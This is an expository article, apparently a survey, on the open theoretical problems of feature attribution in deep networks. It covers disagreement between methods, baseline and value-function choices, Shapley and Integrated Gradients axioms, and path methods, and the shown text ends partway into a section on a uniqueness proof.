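# Open theoretical problems in explaining deep networks by attribution: faithfulness, uniqueness and unification

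## What an attribution is, and what a proof of faithfulness would have to show

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes one output of a trained model, such as the estimated risk that a loan applicant will default, and gives each input feature a score for its part in that output. The features are usually pixels in an image, words in a text, and columns in a table. Engineers use the scores to find out why a model made a mistake, doctors can use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and lenders can use them to give an applicant the reasons for a refusal. Attribution is mainly used for deep neural networks, because a person can learn almost nothing from their weights about why one applicant was rated high risk.

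Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods over the past decade. These methods often return different scores for the same model and input, and no accepted theorem establishes which scores are right.

The model is a function f that turns n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number f(x). For a classifier, f(x) is the score of the class to be explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ) in which φᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is an input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of whatever x contains. The paper argues that when people blame an event on a cause, they already compare the event with the case in which the cause is missing. The definition leaves "contribution" undefined, and most of the theory consists of attempts to define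 it.

Some methods also need the model's output when only some of the features count as present. A value function v(S) gives this output for every set S of features. The simplest one keeps the features in S at their values in x and sets the others to their baseline values.

### Four formulas and one prediction

Gradient×Input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output in that feature's direction, measured at the input itself:

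φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, described this product as a first-order Taylor approximation (a straight-line extrapolation) of how the output would change if the input were zero. The baseline is therefore zero, even though it does not appear in the formula.

Occlusion makes the change instead of extrapolating to it. It moves one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest alone and records the drop:

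φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ)

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) used this one-feature version, with a zero baseline, as their benchmark. They also showed that an older version, which slides a grey patch over an image, produces a map that changes with the size of the patch.

The Shapley value comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on dividing the joint payoff of a game among its players. Here the features are the players and v(S) is the payoff:

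φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the amount it adds to the output when the features in S are already present. The first bracket is a weight. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain this weight as the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added in random order. The score is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders.

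Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the distance that the feature travels:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On a linear model w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with a zero baseline, all four formulas give wᵢxᵢ. They give different results once the model is curved in an input or multiplies inputs together. The function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ does both. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the difference to attribute is 1.

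The partial derivatives of g are 2x₁x₂ and x₁². At (1, 1) they equal 2 and 1, so Gradient×Input gives (2, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives (1, 1). For the Shapley value, v is 1 for both features together and 0 for every smaller set. The feature added second therefore contributes the full 1, and each feature is second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). Along the line (α, α) the partial derivatives are 2α² and α², and their integrals from 0 to 1 give the IG scores (2/3, 1/3).

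| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

These scores are easy to check by hand, and the arithmetic is correct. Gradient×Input overshoots on x₁ because it extrapolates from the slope at the input, which predicts a drop of 2 when the actual drop is 1. Occlusion gives each feature the full score of 1, since removing either one reduces the product to 0. The last two rows differ because the Shapley value depends on g only at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), while IG also depends on how g behaves between them. The functions x₁²x₂, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² are identical at the corners, so the Shapley value gives all three the same scores. IG gives them (2/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3), respectively.

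The function g doesn't determine whether the square should count. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same difficulty with the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) and a zero baseline. IG gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum along the whole path, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Although IG was their own method, they called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

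### Five properties that a method may have

Since examples like these do not show which attribution method is best, theorists have tried to state general properties, or axioms, that a good method should have.

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In game theory the same property goes by the name of efficiency.
- Linearity: the attribution of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
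- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature on which f does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their weights.

All four methods satisfy the last four properties in this form, so only completeness separates them. It rules out Gradient×Input and occlusion, whose scores for g add up to 3 and 2, and leaves the Shapley value and IG. A stronger symmetry axiom, standard in game theory, separates these two. It requires equal scores whenever two features are interchangeable in v, even if they are not interchangeable in f. The features of g are such a pair, so the Shapley value satisfies the axiom and IG does not. Whether to adopt the stronger axiom is the same question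 as the one about the square. Uniqueness theorems, which use a full list of axioms to single out one method, include choices of this kind among their premises.

### How often methods disagree on real models, and why

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of attribution methods disagreeing and made the first broad measurements of it. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, all users of attribution tools, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 24 thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. The interviewees counted methods as disagreeing when they gave different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs.

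The team then ran six methods on models for four datasets. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features and labels them as high or low risk for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. On a classifier of news texts, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.8977. IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. In a separate study, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations, and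 in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

These figures come from models that are small by today's standards, and rank measures are crude. They treat occlusion and the Shapley value as agreeing perfectly on g, though one gives scores twice as large as the other, and they can show a large disagreement when many features have nearly equal scores. The pattern across pairs of methods on the tabular data is more informative. Gradient×Input and IG agreed strongly on every model and measure, while the plain gradient and IG disagreed just as consistently. This pattern comes from the methods' formulas, since random noise would not produce it.

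Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace the disagreement between methods mainly to the baseline in their formulas. They trained networks on synthetic data in which the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, so that they knew each effect. One feature had a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2. Its average score is about 2 against a baseline of zero and about 0 against a baseline of its own mean, and both scores are correct. Once they had centred the inputs on zero, most methods that divide up the output agreed and tracked the true effects closely. But their data contained no interactions and no correlated features, as they acknowledge. The choice of baseline cannot explain the disagreement over g, where all four methods use the same baseline and still give four different answers.

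*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods to two choices: how a method fills in missing features, and how it treats interaction effects, which appear only when several features are present together. It proves that if two methods fill in missing features the same way, their scores differ only by a weighted sum of interaction effects. For g the interaction effect is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 1. Occlusion gives each feature the whole effect, the Shapley value gives each feature half, and a rule that adds each feature alone to the baseline gives neither feature any of it. The theorem therefore accounts exactly for the gap between (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). It cannot account for the gap between (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/3), because it covers only methods that work from v, and IG does not. *GRANITE* presents the two choices as the only sources of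 disagreement, which is true within its framework because it defines disagreement that way.

Disagreement also arises within a single method when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, counts such changes as a source of disagreement, alongside changes of method. For g, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from the Shapley value, IG and occlusion to (0, 1), since only x₂ now differs from the baseline. The three methods now agree, but their agreement is little evidence for the new answer. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) states more generally that agreement between two methods cannot by itself establish that either is faithful to the model.

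### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, or whether an explanation convinces people, from faithfulness, or whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Evaluations had often conflated the two. They thought the worst case might be a judge seeing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with the model's computation. The distinction can also matter legally. American creditors who refuse a loan must state their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring reasons that match the actual basis of the model's decision.

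Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that useful explanations need not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and do better at their task, although the highlighting does not reflect how the model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need one. Similarly, someone may feel that x₁ deserves more credit in g because it is squared, but that is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

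Their definition refers to the model's reasoning process, a more demanding target than most attribution theory adopts. Two networks can compute the same f in different ways, and an implementation-invariant method gives both the same attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much existing work assumes two models reason alike exactly when they make the same predictions. Heat maps over the input depend on a further assumption, that the parts of the input contribute independently, which fails for g because neither feature contributes anything without the other.

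### What a proof would have to show

Every attribution method is faithful to the quantity it is defined to compute. For example, integrated gradients (IG) exactly matches the average slope of the model's output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A useful proof of faithfulness would specify a property of the model that does not depend on the method, and show that the scores match it, exactly or within a known margin, on every input in some class.

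One natural criterion for faithfulness is that when some features are removed, the scores of the remaining features should add up to the output. Since g outputs 0 when only x₁ or only x₂ is present and 1 when both are, this requires φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which is impossible. Any attribution of g therefore predicts at least one of these outputs incorrectly, and which method looks best can depend on which errors we tolerate.

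Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to fail a strict test of faithfulness, because an explanation holds less information than the model and so must differ from it on some input. One such input disproves faithfulness, whereas a proof may have to cover the entire input space. They proposed instead to assess degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space. But there are several ways to measure degree, and Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three common measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

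It remains open whether a prediction like g(1, 1) has a single correct attribution, and it is unclear what one would check a candidate against. Koenen and Wright could compare scores with true effects because they had built their data from separate effects. We know the whole function g, but a true score for x₁ still does not follow from it.

Ancona and colleagues write Gradient×Input, occlusion and IG with one formula, the feature's change from the baseline times a slope of the model. The methods differ only in where they measure that slope. For x₁ in the running example, Gradient×Input uses the slope at the input, which is 2. Occlusion uses the average slope along the edge where only x₁ moves, which is 1, and IG uses the average along the diagonal, which is 2/3. The third open question is whether the formula can give a reason to measure the slope in one place rather than another.

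## Choosing what replaces a missing feature

A network needs a value for every input, so methods that remove a feature have to put something in its place. The choice matters because the replacement can carry its own meaning. In a credit model, for example, an income of zero means that the applicant earns nothing, not that the income is unknown. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) gives two minimum conditions for a value function v. The value v(S) must depend only on the features in S, and it must equal f(x) when S contains every feature. These conditions do not determine v for smaller sets, for which researchers mainly use three definitions. In the formulas below, x_S stands for the values of the features in S, R for the remaining features, and X for an input drawn at random from the data.

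The single-reference value function takes the missing values from one baseline x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

The marginal (or interventional) value function draws the missing values from the data without regard to x_S, and averages the output:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The conditional (or observational) value function averages only over inputs that share the values x_S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

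Under the marginal and conditional definitions, v(∅) is the model's average output, so completeness means the scores add up to f(x) minus that average. The two definitions agree when the features are independent, because x_S then carries no information about the other features. Real features are rarely independent. Sarpong and Commey think the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

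### The baseline can reverse an attribution

In the running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gave all the credit to x₂. A baseline of (0, 1) gives it all to x₁. Here v(∅) = v({2}) = 0 and v({1}) = v({1, 2}) = 1, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). IG also gives (1, 0). Along its path (α, 1), the slope in x₁ is 2α, which integrates to 1, and x₂ gets 0 because it stays constant.

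The model's output cannot determine which of these three points to use as the baseline, because g is 0 at all of them. For a baseline (0, b) with b between 0 and 1, the Shapley values are ((1 + b)/2, (1 − b)/2), and for a baseline (a, 0) they are ((1 − a²)/2, (1 + a²)/2). Baselines at which the model outputs 0 can therefore produce every split of the credit from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

These attributions don't contradict one another, since each explains how the input differs from a different baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. A lender explaining a refusal can pick a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only features the applicant could change receive attribution. They concede that users must then choose a baseline and keep it in mind when reading the scores, and that sometimes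 no baseline is compelling.

With a black baseline, IG and the Shapley value give every black pixel in an image a score of zero, even if the classifier recognises the object by its black parts. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of brain scans, geoscience data and credit-card records in which attributions changed with the baseline. It also cites Sturmfels and colleagues, who compared black, noisy, blurred and maximally distant images as baselines and found that none was best. Tests that delete the top-ranked pixels and record the drop in output do not establish which baseline is best, because they need a replacement value too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, Gradient×Input, IG and occlusion get the best deletion score when zeros replace the deleted pixels, while the plain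 gradient and SmoothGrad get the best score when uniform noise replaces them.

### A feature the model never reads

Averaging over data instead of using one baseline raises a different problem. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates it with a copied feature. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we explain the output at (1, 1).

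| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ alone is present. The marginal definition draws x₁ at random, so the average output stays at 1/2. Under the conditional definition, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the output is 1. The marginal Shapley values are (1/2, 0), because x₁ adds 1/2 in either order and x₂ adds nothing. The conditional values are (1/4, 1/4), because whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing.

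So the conditional choice assigns credit to x₂, a feature that the model f never uses. This doesn't violate Shapley's axioms, which apply to v rather than f. Learning the value of x₂ changes the expected output, so x₂ is not a dummy in the conditional v.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional choice is wrong. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. An explanation of the model concerns the effect of those numbers on the output, and to find the causal effect of a number, one sets it and leaves the other inputs alone. In Judea Pearl's notation for interventions, this gives E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the marginal value function. The argument doesn't require knowing how the real features cause one another. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values,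 defined its scores with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional choice. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. Their main argument is that many different formulas give the same outputs on every input that occurs, as the models x₁ and x₂ do in the copied-feature example. The marginal Shapley values for these models are (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), while the conditional values are (1/4, 1/4) for both.

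The same effect can hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. The overall marginal score for sex fell to zero in the fine-tuned network, but the conditional scores of the two networks remained similar. A supporter of the marginal choice could reply that zero is correct if the fine-tuned network has stopped using that input. But the network may still be inferring sex from other features, which the marginal score for sex would not detect.

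Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They first trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test almost guarantees this, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its mean. Their second experiment used real gene-expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. But switching to conditional scores was not the only way to improve recovery, since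 the marginal ranking also improved when they trained a different linear model that itself spread weight over correlated genes.

Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal choice for explaining the model itself in most applications. That fits a definition of faithfulness as reflecting what the model does. But the same dispute can arise over this definition, because "what the model does" may refer to its outputs on all possible inputs or only on inputs that occur.

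Another option uses causal knowledge about the real features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures the total effect of changing a feature, including effects that pass through other features. In the copied-feature example, this gives x₂ a score of 1/4 if x₂ causes x₁, and 0 if x₁ causes x₂. The attribution therefore depends on the direction of causation, which neither the model nor the data contains.

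### Each choice has a uniqueness theorem

Shapley's uniqueness theorem takes the game v as given, so it applies equally to the marginal game and the conditional game. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless, and they look for theorems about f instead. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, the Shapley value with a single baseline is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. The first, affine scale invariance, requires scores to stay the same when, for example, a temperature is switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The second, demand monotonicity, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature cannot lower its score.

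If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, IG becomes the only method that satisfies the axioms. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and f depends only on the sum of the features. Both theorems take the baseline as given.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves a theorem that supports the conditional choice. If a model's outputs on partial inputs must obey the laws of probability for some data distribution q, the only possible extension of the model is the conditional expectation under q. But the choice of q is also an assumption. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the conditional and random-baseline Shapley values coincide when the features in q are independent, and that a suitable q brings the conditional values arbitrarily close to those of any single baseline. The theorem therefore favours the usual conditional choice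 only if we already assume that q must be the real data distribution.

### Untested inputs and unknown distributions

The marginal choice can require model outputs that nobody has reason to trust. In the copied-feature example, v({2}) uses f at (0, 1), an input that never occurs. This is harmless when f is a known formula, but training does little to constrain a neural network's output there. Frye and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an outlier detector. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden bit, except that in outliers the first five features read the opposite bit. The detector made no errors, but those five features failed to get the five highest marginal scores in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal calculation had mixed features from different points, which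 created new outliers. Frye and colleagues judged the scores by what makes a point unusual in the data, which need not be how the detector reached its output, so the experiment is better evidence of distortion than of unfaithfulness.

Even when replacement values stay close to the data, a model's behaviour in sparse regions can affect the scores, because conditioning on a rare combination of values gives full weight to the few inputs that share it. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a sex-biased income model to reverse the role of sex on unrealistic inputs. Its predictions stayed the same on over 99% of test points, but the marginal score for sex fell below zero and conditional estimates dropped by more than half.

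A more basic difficulty with the conditional choice is that nobody knows the conditional distributions. We can average over the training examples that match x_S, but with continuous features there may be no match except x itself. Then v(S) = f(x) for every non-empty set S, and, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, all features get equal scores whatever the model is. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be, and no rule determines that. Frye and colleagues proposed training a second network to predict the model's output from partial inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that, on a finite dataset, the exact optimum of this training is the same average over exact matches. Strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the data, may keep it from reaching that optimum, but the estimate then depends on the regularisation.

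Because conditional scores can credit features the model doesn't use, they depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality without body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the features to explain, it received credit and the other features' scores shrank. The same dependence explains Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional values violate linearity. Their counterexample explains one model with x alone, another with y alone, and the sum of the two models with both features. If both features are listed every time, the scores do add up.

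### What would justify one baseline

The Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG) satisfy linearity, symmetry and their other axioms at every baseline, so no combination of these axioms can favour one baseline over another. A theorem that selects a baseline would need a premise that distinguishes some input from all others, such as a precise definition of "no information". The theorem would support a claim of faithfulness only if there were also a reason to accept that premise.

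Yeh and colleagues came closest to a theorem of this kind by placing axioms on the value function v itself. One axiom limits how much v can change when f changes in regions with little data. The only function that satisfies all the axioms is v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) · p(x_S, x′_R), where p is the data density. This result still doesn't determine the baseline x′, and it explains the product of f and p instead of f. With a baseline of (0, 0), the copied-feature model gets scores of (1/4, 1/4), so this value function also gives credit to the feature that the model doesn't use.

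Morasso and colleagues define a neutral baseline as one on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally. A boundary usually contains infinitely many points, so their algorithm samples it and needs a second criterion to choose one for each input. They tested it on synthetic data. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for an all-zero input on the grounds that people implicitly describe pictures by comparison with a black image. This is an argument from convention, and what zero represents depends on the encoding. If engineers shift pixel values so that the average is 0, an all-zero image is grey. Cui and Fan acknowledge that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image.

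In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) define "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Their method changes the input in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow the shortest path to this uniform prediction, and it integrates gradients along the way. They measure length with the Fisher–Rao metric, the only one, up to scale, that satisfies a standard invariance condition from statistics. This condition determines the shortest path between two predictions but not which endpoint to use, and they acknowledge that other references may suit other problems. Many inputs can produce the uniform prediction, and the one the method approaches depends on its step sizes and smoothing. Completeness holds for the input it reaches, even if the prediction there is not uniform.

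When no single baseline is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging the scores over baselines drawn from a distribution. The choice of distribution then needs to be justified, because it affects the scores. For g, equal weights on (0, 1) and (1, 0) give Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2), while weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give (3/4, 1/4).

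## Uniqueness theorems for dividing credit among features

A baseline and a value function determine how much output there is to divide, but not how much of it each feature should get. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one division satisfies a list of four axioms. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues claimed a similar result for IG, but they relied on a theorem that does not cover neural networks, and later authors had to add axioms to repair the argument.

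### Shapley's proof

Shapley's theorem is about a game, which is a list of numbers v(S), one for each set S of features. Two of its axioms are linearity and efficiency (the game-theoretic name for completeness). The other two are versions of symmetry and dummy that refer to v instead of f, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives them in this form:

- Symmetry: features i and j get equal scores if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither.
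- Dummy: feature i gets zero if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S.

The proof breaks v into interaction effects. The effect d(T) of a set T is the part of the output that appears only when all features of T are present. To find it, we subtract the effects of all smaller sets inside T from v(T):

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R), summed over all sets R inside T other than T itself

Adding the effects back together recovers the game, since v(S) is the sum of d(T) over all sets T inside S. So every game is a sum of simple games, one for each T, which pay d(T) when all of T is present and nothing otherwise. The axioms leave no freedom in a simple game:

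1. Features outside T never change the payoff, so by dummy they get zero.
2. Features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores.
3. The scores add up to d(T) by efficiency, so each feature in T gets d(T)/|T|.

Linearity then requires the scores for v to be the sum of the scores for the simple games:

φᵢ = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

At most one method can therefore satisfy the four axioms. The average marginal contribution over all orders satisfies them, so it must equal this formula. For example, the function 3x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) has v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 4, so the effects are 3 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 1 for the pair. The Shapley values are 3 + 1/2 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

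This proof takes v as given and makes no reference to the network f. With a single baseline, v contains the output of f only at the corners of the box between baseline and input, so the choice of v leaves out everything f does between those corners. That choice is a further premise of the theorem, although it isn't listed among the axioms.

### What each axiom excludes

Without efficiency, many more methods qualify. One is the Banzhaf value, from the study of voting power, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over all sets S with equal weights. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, a feature adds 1 only when both others are present, which is true of one set in four. So each Banzhaf value is 1/4, and the three add up to 3/4 instead of 1. Occlusion also qualifies, with a score of 1 for each feature.

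Without the dummy axiom, we could divide f(x) − f(x′) equally among all features. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, this gives half of the credit to x₂, which does not affect the output.

Without symmetry, we could give each feature a fixed weight and split every interaction effect in proportion to the weights, which produces a weighted Shapley value. In the running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, weights of 2 and 1 give (2/3, 1/3), the same scores as IG. This match is a coincidence, because the same weights give (2/3, 1/3) for x₁x₂², where IG gives (1/3, 2/3).

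Asymmetric Shapley values drop symmetry differently, by averaging over only some feature orders, such as those that put causes before effects. In the copied-feature example with the conditional value function, they give (1/2, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0, 1/2) if x₂ causes x₁. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

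Without the linearity axiom, a method could give nothing to dummy features and split the total equally among the rest, as Kumar and colleagues describe. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), this method gives (2, 2), while every method in the earlier comparison gives (3, 1).

### Objections to the axioms

The linearity axiom draws the most criticism. In game theory, a player in two games may well care about the total payoff, but Kumar and colleagues see little meaning in the sum of two games between features. They cite Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others.

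Sundararajan and Najmi call linearity "a natural requirement with obvious justification" without giving the justification. A better defence is that engineers add models together. If a lender averages the outputs of five networks, it seems reasonable that the explanation of the average should be the average of the five explanations. This argument is weaker for a single network, whose layers apply nonlinear functions to their sums. Kumar and colleagues concede that scores for an additive model seem to need linearity to mean anything, since splitting the credit for 3x₁ + x₂ equally hides the coefficients.

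Another reply is that Shapley's uniqueness result does not need linearity. *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (2020) notes that a monotonicity axiom can replace both linearity and dummy. Peyton Young proved this in 1985. His axiom compares two games without adding them. If a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features in one game as in the other, its score in that game must be at least as high. The equal split violates this axiom. The feature x₁ always adds 3 in both 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 5x₂, so its scores should be equal, but the equal split gives it 2 in the first model and 4 in the second. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value because of linearity must also reject at least one of Young's axiom, symmetry and efficiency.

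Kumar and colleagues support their objection with a model that multiplies n independent features, each with a mean of zero. The average output is zero unless all features are present, so every feature has a Shapley value of f(x)/n, even if one feature's value is far larger than the others. The equal scores follow from symmetry and efficiency alone, because all the features are interchangeable in v. Dropping linearity would therefore not change the scores, although Kumar and colleagues present them as a problem with linearity. To give the larger value more credit, a method would need a different value function or information about f that v leaves out.

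Their other examples also concern symmetry and efficiency. In one, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people would attribute its long wings to the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome among all three causes conflicts with this preference. If v is 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are present, and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature therefore ranks first, in agreement with the human explanation, but the mutations together still get a third of the credit.

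The division also depends on how many causes we list. For a beetle with one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each. Adding a redundant second mutation lowers the genetic share to 1/3. Conditional Shapley values have the same weakness, as we saw with the mortality model without BMI. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers if one includes a harmless feature that perfectly matches a sensitive one and the other leaves it out.

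Efficiency can also produce a score that is easy to misread. For the one-feature model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so efficiency alone gives x a score of 2. A person who wants a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to raise x, but f is already at its maximum.

### Paths from the baseline to the input

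IG uses the values of f between the corners, and it belongs to a family called path methods. A path γ(t) moves from the baseline x′ at t = 0 to the input x at t = 1. At every moment the output changes by the slope in each feature times the speed at which that feature moves. A path method adds up the part due to feature i:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

By the chain rule, the scores sum to the total change in f along the path, f(x) − f(x′). Completeness therefore holds for every path on which f is smooth, but each feature's score depends on the path. In the running example, if x₁ moves first, g stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ gets all the credit.

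| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of these two paths (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight line (t, t) (IG) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Curve (t, t²) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value is an average of path methods, one for each order of the features. Its paths run along the edges of the box, so it depends only on the function's values at the corners. In the last row, a single curved path gives the same scores for g as the Shapley value.

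Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate how the path divides credit for the function x₁x₂. If we draw the path in the unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The scores always sum to 1, so bending the path transfers credit from one feature to the other.

### The borrowed theorem and its gap

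Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by claiming first that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and then that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They relied on axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate errors of the attribution method from errors of the model and effects of altering the data.

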